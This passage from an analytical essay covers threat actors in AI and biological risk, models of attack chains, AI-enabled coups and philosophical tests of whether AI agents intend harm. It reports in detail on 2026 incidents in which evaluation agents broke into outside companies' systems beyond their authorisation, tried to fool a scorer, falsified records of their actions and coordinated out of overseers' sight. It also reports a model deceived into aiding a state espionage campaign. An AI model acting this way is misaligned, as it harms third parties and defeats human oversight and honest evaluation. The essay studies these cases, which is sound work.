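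An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a weak actor passes each step with probability 0.1 and a strong one with probability 0.9. Over five steps, the weak actor succeeds with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, and the strong one with 0.9^5, or about 59%. The strong actor is therefore about 59,000 times as likely to succeed. If one step remains, it is only nine times as likely. With N steps, the advantage is 9^N, so each step removed divides it by nine.

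The table applies this to ten strong actors and 10,000 weak ones, assuming that each tries once.

| Steps | Expected successes by strong actors | Expected successes by weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 10 | 58% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 100 | 93% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1,000 | 99% |

As the chain shortens, the strong actors' successes rise by only about 50%, because they were already likely to succeed, while the weak actors' successes rise ten-thousandfold. Anything that lets people skip steps, such as a service that does part of the work for them, therefore makes attacks more common, and most of the danger then comes from people whom nobody previously had reason to worry about.

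Real steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step limits success the most. Suppose a weak actor passes four steps with probability 0.9 each and the fifth with probability 0.001. Making the four easy steps certain would multiply the overall chance of success by only about 1.5, while raising the chance at the hard step to 0.01 would multiply it by ten. A test that shows AI helping with many easy steps may therefore be a poor measure of the danger.

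The model starts with actors who already intend an attack, so its result depends on how many actors of each kind intend one. If strong actors in the five-step example were a hundred times less likely to try than weak ones, their expected successes would fall from 5.9 to about 0.06. Weak actors would then account for nearly two-thirds of all expected successes, even with all five steps in place.

### Disagreement about difficulty and willingness

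Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step towards a catastrophic biological weapon is tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and perhaps tens of millions. He thinks neither better laboratory tools nor a cleverer AI would remove this obstacle, because overcoming it requires information about the outside world that people would have to collect at great expense. On this view, only a well-resourced actor working deliberately could do this, so governments should spend less effort restricting large numbers of biologists and more on detecting the few big programmes.

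Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attributed most of the danger to the many weak actors. Their main result was the opposite, so he largely agrees with them about long chains. His argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that empirical data are lacking. If he is wrong about how hard that one step is, the case for relaxing controls on individuals becomes much weaker.

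*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to non-state actors. It expects that many people would want a catastrophe if the technology became widely available, and argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits. States have the means, but the post considers deliberate use about as unlikely as a deliberate nuclear attack. More than 80% of the risk it assigns to state programmes comes from unauthorised or accidental release. By its own account, the post relies on "vibes and heuristics", so its estimates deserve little weight. The point about accidents is still useful because it means that a risk from a state need not be intentional, even when the state has built a weapon.

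Montague and the post disagree mainly about how difficult an attack will be in the future. If the hardest step stays hard, individuals' willingness to attack matters little, because almost none of them could succeed. If AI makes that step easy, states' advantage shrinks, and their reluctance to attack becomes more important in comparing them with individuals.

### How much AI helps weak and strong actors

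Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI made biological attacks easier for individuals and very small groups. He multiplies the number of people by the share with the necessary skills, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. In his scenario, AI gives the laboratory skills to an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and also helps with planning. The annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

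Righetti's figures also show the shift that Sandberg and Nelson predict. Without AI assistance, specialists with doctorates in laboratory biology make up about half of the capable people he expects to try in a year, though there are only about 150,000 such specialists in the world. With AI assistance, their share falls to about a tenth. This calculation uses his rounded figures and ignores people who would be stopped. But he assumes that AI greatly improves people's skills, and he leaves states for separate analysis.

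*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), of which Righetti is a senior author, reports a trial of whether AI gives beginners such skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human help on five laboratory tasks that stand in for a more dangerous procedure. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence.

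Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The models sometimes gave clear instructions, but for one task they often suggested the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with AI rated AI less useful at the end than in the second week.

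Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The same model estimated that AI made success at the core sequence only 1.3 times as likely, whereas a gain of 1.4 times on each of three independent tasks would multiply to 2.7. One possible reason is that the few participants able to finish the sequence would have done well at each task without AI.

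The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect. At the top of its 95% range for the core sequence, about 17% of people with AI would have succeeded, roughly ten percentage points more than without it, which is about the gain Righetti's scenario assumes. The trial makes a gain this large unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models, but doesn't rule it out. Models have improved considerably since then, and no published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists or states.

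In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on its tests of the models, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. The assessment does not establish that such actors want to attack or how much more likely they would be to succeed.

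Anthropic's statement is compatible with the trial's result because the two concern different actors and different models. Help for strong actors can also matter as much as help for weak ones. In the five-step example, an AI that made the ten strong actors certain to pass every step would add about four successes, while one that doubled the weak actors' chance at each step would add about three. But neither the trial nor the statement covers the effect on a trained person working alone. Such people may be in the middle of the S-shaped curve, where extra help makes the most difference.

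### Companies, insiders and coups

Some actors are hard to classify by size. A company that trains an advanced model already has what the strongest attackers described by RAND might spend a billion dollars trying to steal. It may have more technical skill than most states, but it has no army, and a government can inspect it, fine it or close it. Companies usually want profit rather than destruction, so the harm they do is more likely to be a foreseen side effect than a purpose. Grouping them with terrorists because both are organisations without a territory would hide these important differences. States are also hard to classify when they act through criminal groups.

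Insiders have few resources of their own but can use those of the organisation they work for. According to the US Department of Justice, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. In the risk-chain model, an insider is a weak actor who starts partway along the chain. If access lets them skip four of the five steps, their chance of success rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Insiders are also a problem for AI companies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of the methods behind a model, whereas the model's weights are large files that a company can try to keep from leaving the building.

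AI could also allow a few people to seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people planning a coup have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI systems could replace many of them. It identifies three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. The people best placed to seize power in these ways are heads of government, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

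The risk-chain model helps to explain why replacing people with AI systems matters. Every person a plot needs could refuse or inform the police. If a plot needs twenty people to go along with it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is about 12%. If AI systems replace eighteen of them, the chance rises to 81%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another.

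A group of this kind can move from one category to another. Its members might begin as a few employees of a company and end as the government, and their actions would then count as those of a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend safeguards that apply before anyone seizes power, including rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems. A scheme that recorded only who was in charge when the harm occurred would miss the stage when these safeguards could work.

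## Whether an AI system can intend harm

Comparing states, groups and individuals as attackers assumes that people can intend harm. Whether an AI system can is disputed, partly because the word "intend" combines three questions: whether the system has aims at all, whether it aimed at a particular harm or caused it while aiming at something else, and whether it makes sense to blame the system even if it aimed at the harm.

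Whether something intends harm is a separate question from whether it deserves blame. A guard dog may mean to bite a burglar, but nobody would put it on trial. A driver who hits a child while texting did not intend to, but still deserves a great deal of blame. Someone can therefore believe both that OpenAI's agents were trying to get into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 and that only OpenAI should be held responsible.

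### Two standards for having aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. He called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". An engineer could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code, but it is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules. The standard is undemanding, and Dennett accepted that even a thermostat meets it in a minimal sense, though talk of its desires adds nothing to an account of how it works.

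Other philosophers, such as Michael Bratman, set a stricter standard and treat an intention as a commitment to a plan. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday works out how to reach the airport, turns down a dinner that evening, and doesn't reconsider the trip every hour. A thermostat does nothing like this. An AI agent that writes out a plan and keeps to it for two days might have an intention in this sense, unless the written plan has little to do with what produces its behaviour.

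Computer scientists have built formal models of beliefs, desires and intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that these models usually assume intention without defining it and don't fit easily with systems that learn from data. They instead define intention by an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. Their definition covers only which outcomes the agent was trying to bring about, not what intentions are made of.

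### A test for what an agent was after

The rough idea of intention comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected that outcome. Ward and colleagues give a more exact version, which compares the agent's chosen action with an alternative it passed over. The agent intended the outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under the alternative would make the alternative at least as good for the agent as the chosen action.

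In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

The test also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to find beans, work the machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. It would skip any of these steps that someone else had already taken care of, so it intends all of them, including resisting shutdown, even though its only goal is to fetch coffee.

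Intent depends on the world as the agent believes it to be. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

The test for intent needs refining for agents who have several reasons to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb where two people are having lunch. He wants both dead, and either death would be reason enough. If one victim were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately implies that he intended neither. The solution is to find a set of outcomes that would remove his reason to plant the bomb if they were all guaranteed, and to count every outcome in the set as intended. The set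 must include only outcomes needed to remove his reason, because otherwise any side effect could be added and counted as intended.

The two definitions differ on whether an agent can intend a lucky outcome. Suppose a video app's algorithm is rewarded for viewing time and scores highest when a user falls asleep with the app running. According to Ward and colleagues, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends for the user to fall asleep, even though it can't influence whether that happens. Ward and colleagues' own definition excludes outcomes that an agent doesn't believe it can affect. This seems right, since otherwise a system could count as intending a harm merely because it stood to gain from it.

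### An agent that breaks in to pass a test

Suppose an agent has to pass a test. If it breaks into an outside company's computers, it will find material that gives it a 0.9 chance of passing. If it works honestly, its chance is 0.2. It values a pass at 1 and a failure at 0, and gives no weight to the company's loss. Breaking in is worth 0.9 to the agent and honest work 0.2, so it breaks in.

An evaluator can determine what the agent intended by supposing, for each result of the break-in, that honest work would have produced it too, and then working out how valuable honest work would be under that assumption.

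| Result that honest work would also produce | Value of honest work | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes whenever the break-in would have let it pass | At least 0.9 | Yes, as its end |
| The agent has access to the company's computers | 0.9 | Yes, as a means |
| The company suffers the loss | 0.2 | No |

If the agent already had access, it could use the material and pass with probability 0.9 without breaking in. But if the company were going to suffer the loss anyway, honest work would still be worth only 0.2, and the agent would have just as much reason to break in. The loss is a side effect that the agent may or may not have foreseen.

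An agent with some concern for the company could also break in without intending the loss. If it subtracted 0.5 for the loss, breaking in would be worth 0.4, still more than the 0.2 for honest work. Honest work becomes the better choice only when the agent subtracts more than 0.7. The test for purpose therefore can't distinguish an indifferent agent from one that cares too little, although a developer would want to know how much more weight the agent must give the loss.

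Whether the agent intended harm also depends on which harm an investigator asks about. The agent intended the unauthorised entry as a means to its goal, but it didn't intend the cost of cleaning up. A company spokesman who says that the agent meant no harm and a victim who says that it broke in deliberately could therefore both be right.

### Purpose, expectation and knowledge

Purpose is only one of the criteria for intent. *The AI risk repository*, the MIT database, counts a harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues ask whether the system knowingly caused a harm that its developer didn't want. The next table applies simple versions of the three criteria to the company's loss, comparing four agents that break in for different reasons or with different beliefs.

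| The agent | Was the loss its purpose? | Did it expect the loss? | Did it know the loss was unwanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to pass, expects the loss, and knows its developer forbids it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wants to pass, expects the loss, and believes that everyone concerned agreed to it | No | Yes | No |
| Wants to pass and expects no loss | No | No | No |
| Wants to cause the loss because it believes its developer asked for this | Yes | Yes | No |

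One case counts as intentional harm under the first criterion, three under the second, and one under the third, though not the same one as under the first. Two reports could therefore give the same facts about the same incidents but different figures for how often AI systems intend harm.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) considers "oblique intent", which roughly matches knowledge in the Model Penal Code. A person obliquely intends a side effect if it is almost certain to occur should their plan succeed, even if the plan is unlikely to succeed. Someone who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect insurance on the plane obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even if the bomb will probably fail. An agent that had only a one-in-ten chance of getting into the company's computers could also meet this standard.

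Ashton argues that courts often treat oblique intent as equally culpable and should find it easier to establish in an algorithm. A second paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), offers formal definitions that don't require knowing how much the actor values each outcome. This helps with AI systems, because an investigator may be able to show that an agent could foresee a loss without knowing whether the agent cared about it.

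An indifferent agent may be as dangerous as a hostile one to anyone in its way, but knowing an agent's purpose still helps to predict what it will do next. If a company quickly uses a backup to restore files that an agent deleted, the agent has a reason to come back if it wanted to destroy them, but not if it wanted to pass a test. If the company changes its passwords before the agent has found what it needs, the agent has a reason to look for another way in whichever goal it had.

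### Reading aims from behaviour

Nobody can look up what a trained system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test. The experimenter brings about an outcome in advance and observes whether the system then acts differently. If so, this is evidence that the system was pursuing that outcome.

Researchers have studied intent in AI agents using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on this version, then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there, although it would have looked that way during training. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was put in front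 of it.

Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept steering the conversation towards bananas when the user mentioned an apple instead. These demonstrations used single conversations, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about GPT-4.

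Another conversation shows how the method can go wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him, since it stopped once he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the sentence changed more than whether the user already knew how to make the explosive. This is a serious problem with language models, because the usual way to tell them that something has happened is to add words, which can have other effects.

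The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat turns the heating off if someone else warms the room, so it would count as intending the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. They think GPT-4 arguably fits that model approximately, but concede that it is unclear how closely language models fit it.

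### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion is a much larger case and has a long written record. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They ran under reduced safeguards, and most of them used a research model that OpenAI had never released.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a formal starting date of 26 June, but almost everything the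 investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI system must attack a program using one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in this way, so many agents had impossible tasks. The instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of these later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

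According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had developed a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They hesitated to use it because they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check, and METR thinks the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how to fool the scorer.

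### What the agents were after

Early accounts held that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed this explanation from OpenAI. METR instead found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by a search for answers, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

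The investigators had an AI system review the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 66 wanted login details or computing resources that the group could share, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. When limited to one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and considers the two main motives hard to separate.

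If METR is right about the main motive, many of the agents would have had no reason to enter Hugging Face's systems if they had already known how the scorer worked. By Ward and colleagues' test, they therefore intended to learn about the scorer, and they intended the entry as a means of doing so. The check they feared didn't exist, but the test depends on what they believed. Any harm to Hugging Face was a side effect unless some agent wanted it, and METR reports no sign that any did.

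The agents fit the simple model of the test-taker less well in two ways. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful. Some also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Such an agent would still have had a reason to act if it had been guaranteed a pass, so a test of its aims would have to include what it hoped to do for the group.

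Some of the agents' conduct meets even the stricter requirement that intention involve plans. They divided up work, asked others to hold off, and mostly waited for replies. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and proposed this to the others first. Another objected that it would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Keeping to a shared decision like this is much closer to what Bratman's traveller does than to what a thermostat does.

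What the agents knew matters more under the other two criteria. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, METR found that agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, and it found none that concluded the attack was part of the task. This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) report in July that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen login details.

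OpenAI describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and they would also count as misaligned under Shah and colleagues' criterion, at least for the agents that recognised they had no permission. The programmer Simon Willison called the same event an "accidental attack" in the blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Both labels are defensible. The attack was accidental in the sense that nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended it, but hundreds of agents were trying to get in.

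### Written reasoning as evidence

Most of this evidence is text that the models wrote while working, which is a good reason to be cautious about it. The models learned from human writing, which is full of people giving reasons, so they would probably produce plausible reasons whether or not these explained their behaviour. For example, the remark that peers were doing it could be an imitation of a human excuse.

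The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious file with an innocent description, and the reviewing model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

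OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said the removals affected nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. It also admitted that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and asked for the access that official accident investigators get.

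Many agents aimed to deceive the scorer by falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified tests. But the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which was often open about the cheating, and some seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't see that reasoning. This makes the reasoning more credible, because text that an agent doesn't expect to count against it is better evidence than text written for an examiner.

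The text an agent writes is most convincing when it predicts the agent's behaviour. The agent that wrote about the risks of deleting machines left them alone, as far as METR knows, and the agent that acknowledged the objection to its email dropped the plan. METR also found that agents very rarely wrote about hiding from people, but this is weaker evidence because an agent could act deceptively without writing about it, as the innocent description on the malicious file suggests.

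### Blame without intent

None of this establishes that anyone should blame the agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. They start with how much the chosen action raised the probability of the bad outcome compared with an alternative, then reduce that figure if the alternative would have cost more. Suppose a developer could have cut the chance of an intrusion from 30% to 5% with stronger isolation, at an extra cost of one tenth of the reference amount for costs. The developer's degree of blame is then 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225, whether or not the developer wanted an intrusion.

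The probabilities needn't be the ones the person had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he hasn't read the warnings that came with it. They would judge him by what he should have believed. The same standard is highly relevant to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop dates the start of the behaviour to May. According to METR, the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused some evaluations to investigate, then approved a restart on 7 July. The contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes the claim that guardrails the company uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe,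 which, if true, means that a suitable safeguard already existed.

The formula could also be applied to an AI agent, since it needs only a choice, some alternatives and their costs. But calculating a figure does not resolve the objection that software has no money to fine and no liberty to lose. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it is hard to describe as holding the model to account.

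Praising an AI system raises the same problem. Another commenter on LessWrong wanted people to honour the agent that refused to join the attack. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow blame for unintended outcomes but praise only for intended ones, so honouring the agent would assume more about its mind than blaming the others would.

### Aims or optimisation

A sceptic can accept all these observations and still deny that they reveal intentions. The security executive Bernard Montel argues that a misbehaving model is only doing what training optimised it to do. If he is right, saying that the model "wanted" to pass only describes the same process in words made for people. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against using "believes", "knows" and "intends" of such systems because these words encourage people to see a human mind where there is none. The sceptic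 can also point out that even a thermostat can satisfy a behavioural test.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from the Hugging Face case that the agents had experiences or deserved punishment. It is a weaker objection to talk of aims in Dennett's sense. Explaining behaviour by optimisation doesn't rule out explaining it by aims, just as describing someone's brain cells doesn't show that she didn't want coffee. And a system's training history alone doesn't show what it will do in new circumstances. Both CoinRun agents had learned to get coins, but only one went after a coin in an unfamiliar place. Describing them by their aims captures this difference in a few words.

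The dispute is therefore partly about whether describing AI systems as having aims predicts their behaviour better than the alternatives do. Such descriptions would gain support if agents stopped attacking whenever they already had what they were apparently after, and found different routes when someone blocked the first. They would gain further support if researchers could find a representation of the goal inside the model and redirect the behaviour by changing it. It would favour the sceptic if agents broke into systems even when they had nothing to gain, if trivial changes in wording switched them between attacking and refusing, or if editing their written reasons left their actions unchanged.

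The Hugging Face incident suggests a direct experiment. Researchers could run the same agents in a sealed copy of the environment, give half of them a full description of the scorer at the start, and see whether fewer agents in that half attacked. They could also compare agents whose tasks were impossible with agents whose tasks were merely hard. METR reports that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. This fits the view that they were trying to pass, but nobody had planned the comparison.

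In July, shortly before starting its own investigation, METR called for inquiries into what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training produces them, The Decoder reported. That investigation did not cover the effects of training, and METR couldn't run new tests on the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer had access to that model either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%, is still publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its cybersecurity safeguards for the evaluations, so outsiders could not fully reproduce the conditions without the company's help.

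## Who counts as the actor when several act together

An AI incident can involve several people, companies and AI systems with different intentions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI was trying to measure what its models could do, while the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A scheme that gives each incident a single actor needs a rule for choosing one, and different rules can lead to different choices.

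### Three cases with several participants

In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a target's systems to attacking them, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of data to take. Between these decisions, Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

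The operators got this help by falsely telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and by splitting the operation into tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

In 2026, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how this happened in its tests. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a mock target to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

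Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while maintaining that its environment was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it realised they were real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

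The third case had no mock target. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached three other government systems. The portal holds aggregate figures, not individual claims. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that the agent had run into blocks while looking for information. The Australian government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell it about the breach.

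### Rules that pick one actor

Critch and Tsimerman's first-match rule picks the first actor on a fixed list who fits. Their list is for omnicide, but one can adapt it to break-ins by asking who intended to enter a real system without permission. The espionage then counts as the work of a state, because states come first on the list. This label doesn't show that a private company's model carried out most of the operation. It also depends on evidence about the sponsor. If Anthropic were wrong about the sponsor, the category would change to institutions or individuals, even though the intrusions would have been the same.

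Sometimes there is no evidence of who was responsible. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government systems in July 2026, in which AI agents took more than 2,500 personnel files. The government confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit. The first-match rule cannot classify this case until somebody establishes who was behind it.

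Another rule is to trace back from the harm to the last person who made a free and informed decision to cause it. Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* gives such decisions special weight. If someone leaves a door unlocked and a burglar walks in, people usually say that the burglar caused the theft. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) cites the book for the point that the law sometimes treats a third party's deliberate malicious act as an abnormal intervention, which affects what counts as the cause.

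Under this rule, the operators count as the actor in the espionage case. Claude acted after they did, but it was mistaken about what it was taking part in, so its decisions were not informed, even if an AI system can make free ones. In the evaluations, no human being counts as the actor, since neither company knew about the open connection. Opus 4.7 might count, because it knew that its target was real, but only if an AI system's choices can be free. The rule's main drawback is that it ignores whoever left a system unsecured, and securing the system may be the easiest remedy.

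Lawyers often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as planned, so the misconfiguration meets this test. But other factors meet it too. Anthropic thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if their instructions had said which systems were in scope, and some of the companies had weak passwords. The test identifies necessary conditions without ranking them, and the list could extend to the firm that made the computer chips.

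A necessary condition for an incident may also explain less of it than it seems to. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests, and agents still took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Live Science. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for some of these. ComplexDiscovery adds that none of the models escaped its test environment, and warns against confusing an escape with behaviour that goes beyond the task. The misconfiguration gave Anthropic's models a route to real companies, but it doesn't explain why some models continued after seeing signs that the companies were real.

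One way to shorten the list of necessary conditions is to look for whatever departed from a norm. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard, a court could call it a cause of the death. If it met the standard but broke under extreme force, the circumstances of the crash are blamed. An open connection in a supposedly sealed test is like the substandard belt. But attacking a company one knows to be real also departs from a norm, so this approach may still leave the developer, the tester and the model on the list.

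*The AI Risk Spectrum* and *TASRA* classify risks by who was mainly responsible or accountable. This is closer to what most people want to know, but the answer can depend on who gives it. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to its own incidents, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Yet Irregular told NPR (2026) that the two companies' incidents were of the same nature. Someone who relied on the developers' statements would blame the tester in one case and the developer in the other for much the same failure. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable" when so much is at stake,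 which suggests that the senator does not think hiring an outside tester relieves a developer of responsibility.

### Several labels, or one for each stage

Shah and colleagues avoid the choice by allowing an incident to have several labels. The espionage could be misuse by the operators, and also misalignment if Claude had enough information to recognise what they were doing. But the labels aren't weighted, so an incident where the model's part was trivial is classified the same way as one where it was decisive.

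A record can instead name an actor for each stage. Anthropic's espionage report does roughly this by describing the AI's role in each of six phases. People did most of the target selection, and Claude wrote the documentation by itself. In the phases between these, Claude worked for hours at a time, with a few minutes of human review between stretches.

This is probably the most informative method, but it can still mislead anyone who adds up stages or hours. Claude was the main actor by either count, although the operators could have stopped an intrusion at any point where it needed their approval. Some failures also happen between stages. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood what each expected of the other, so a record that assigned the test's design to one company and its running to the other could omit the fault entirely.

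### Degree of responsibility

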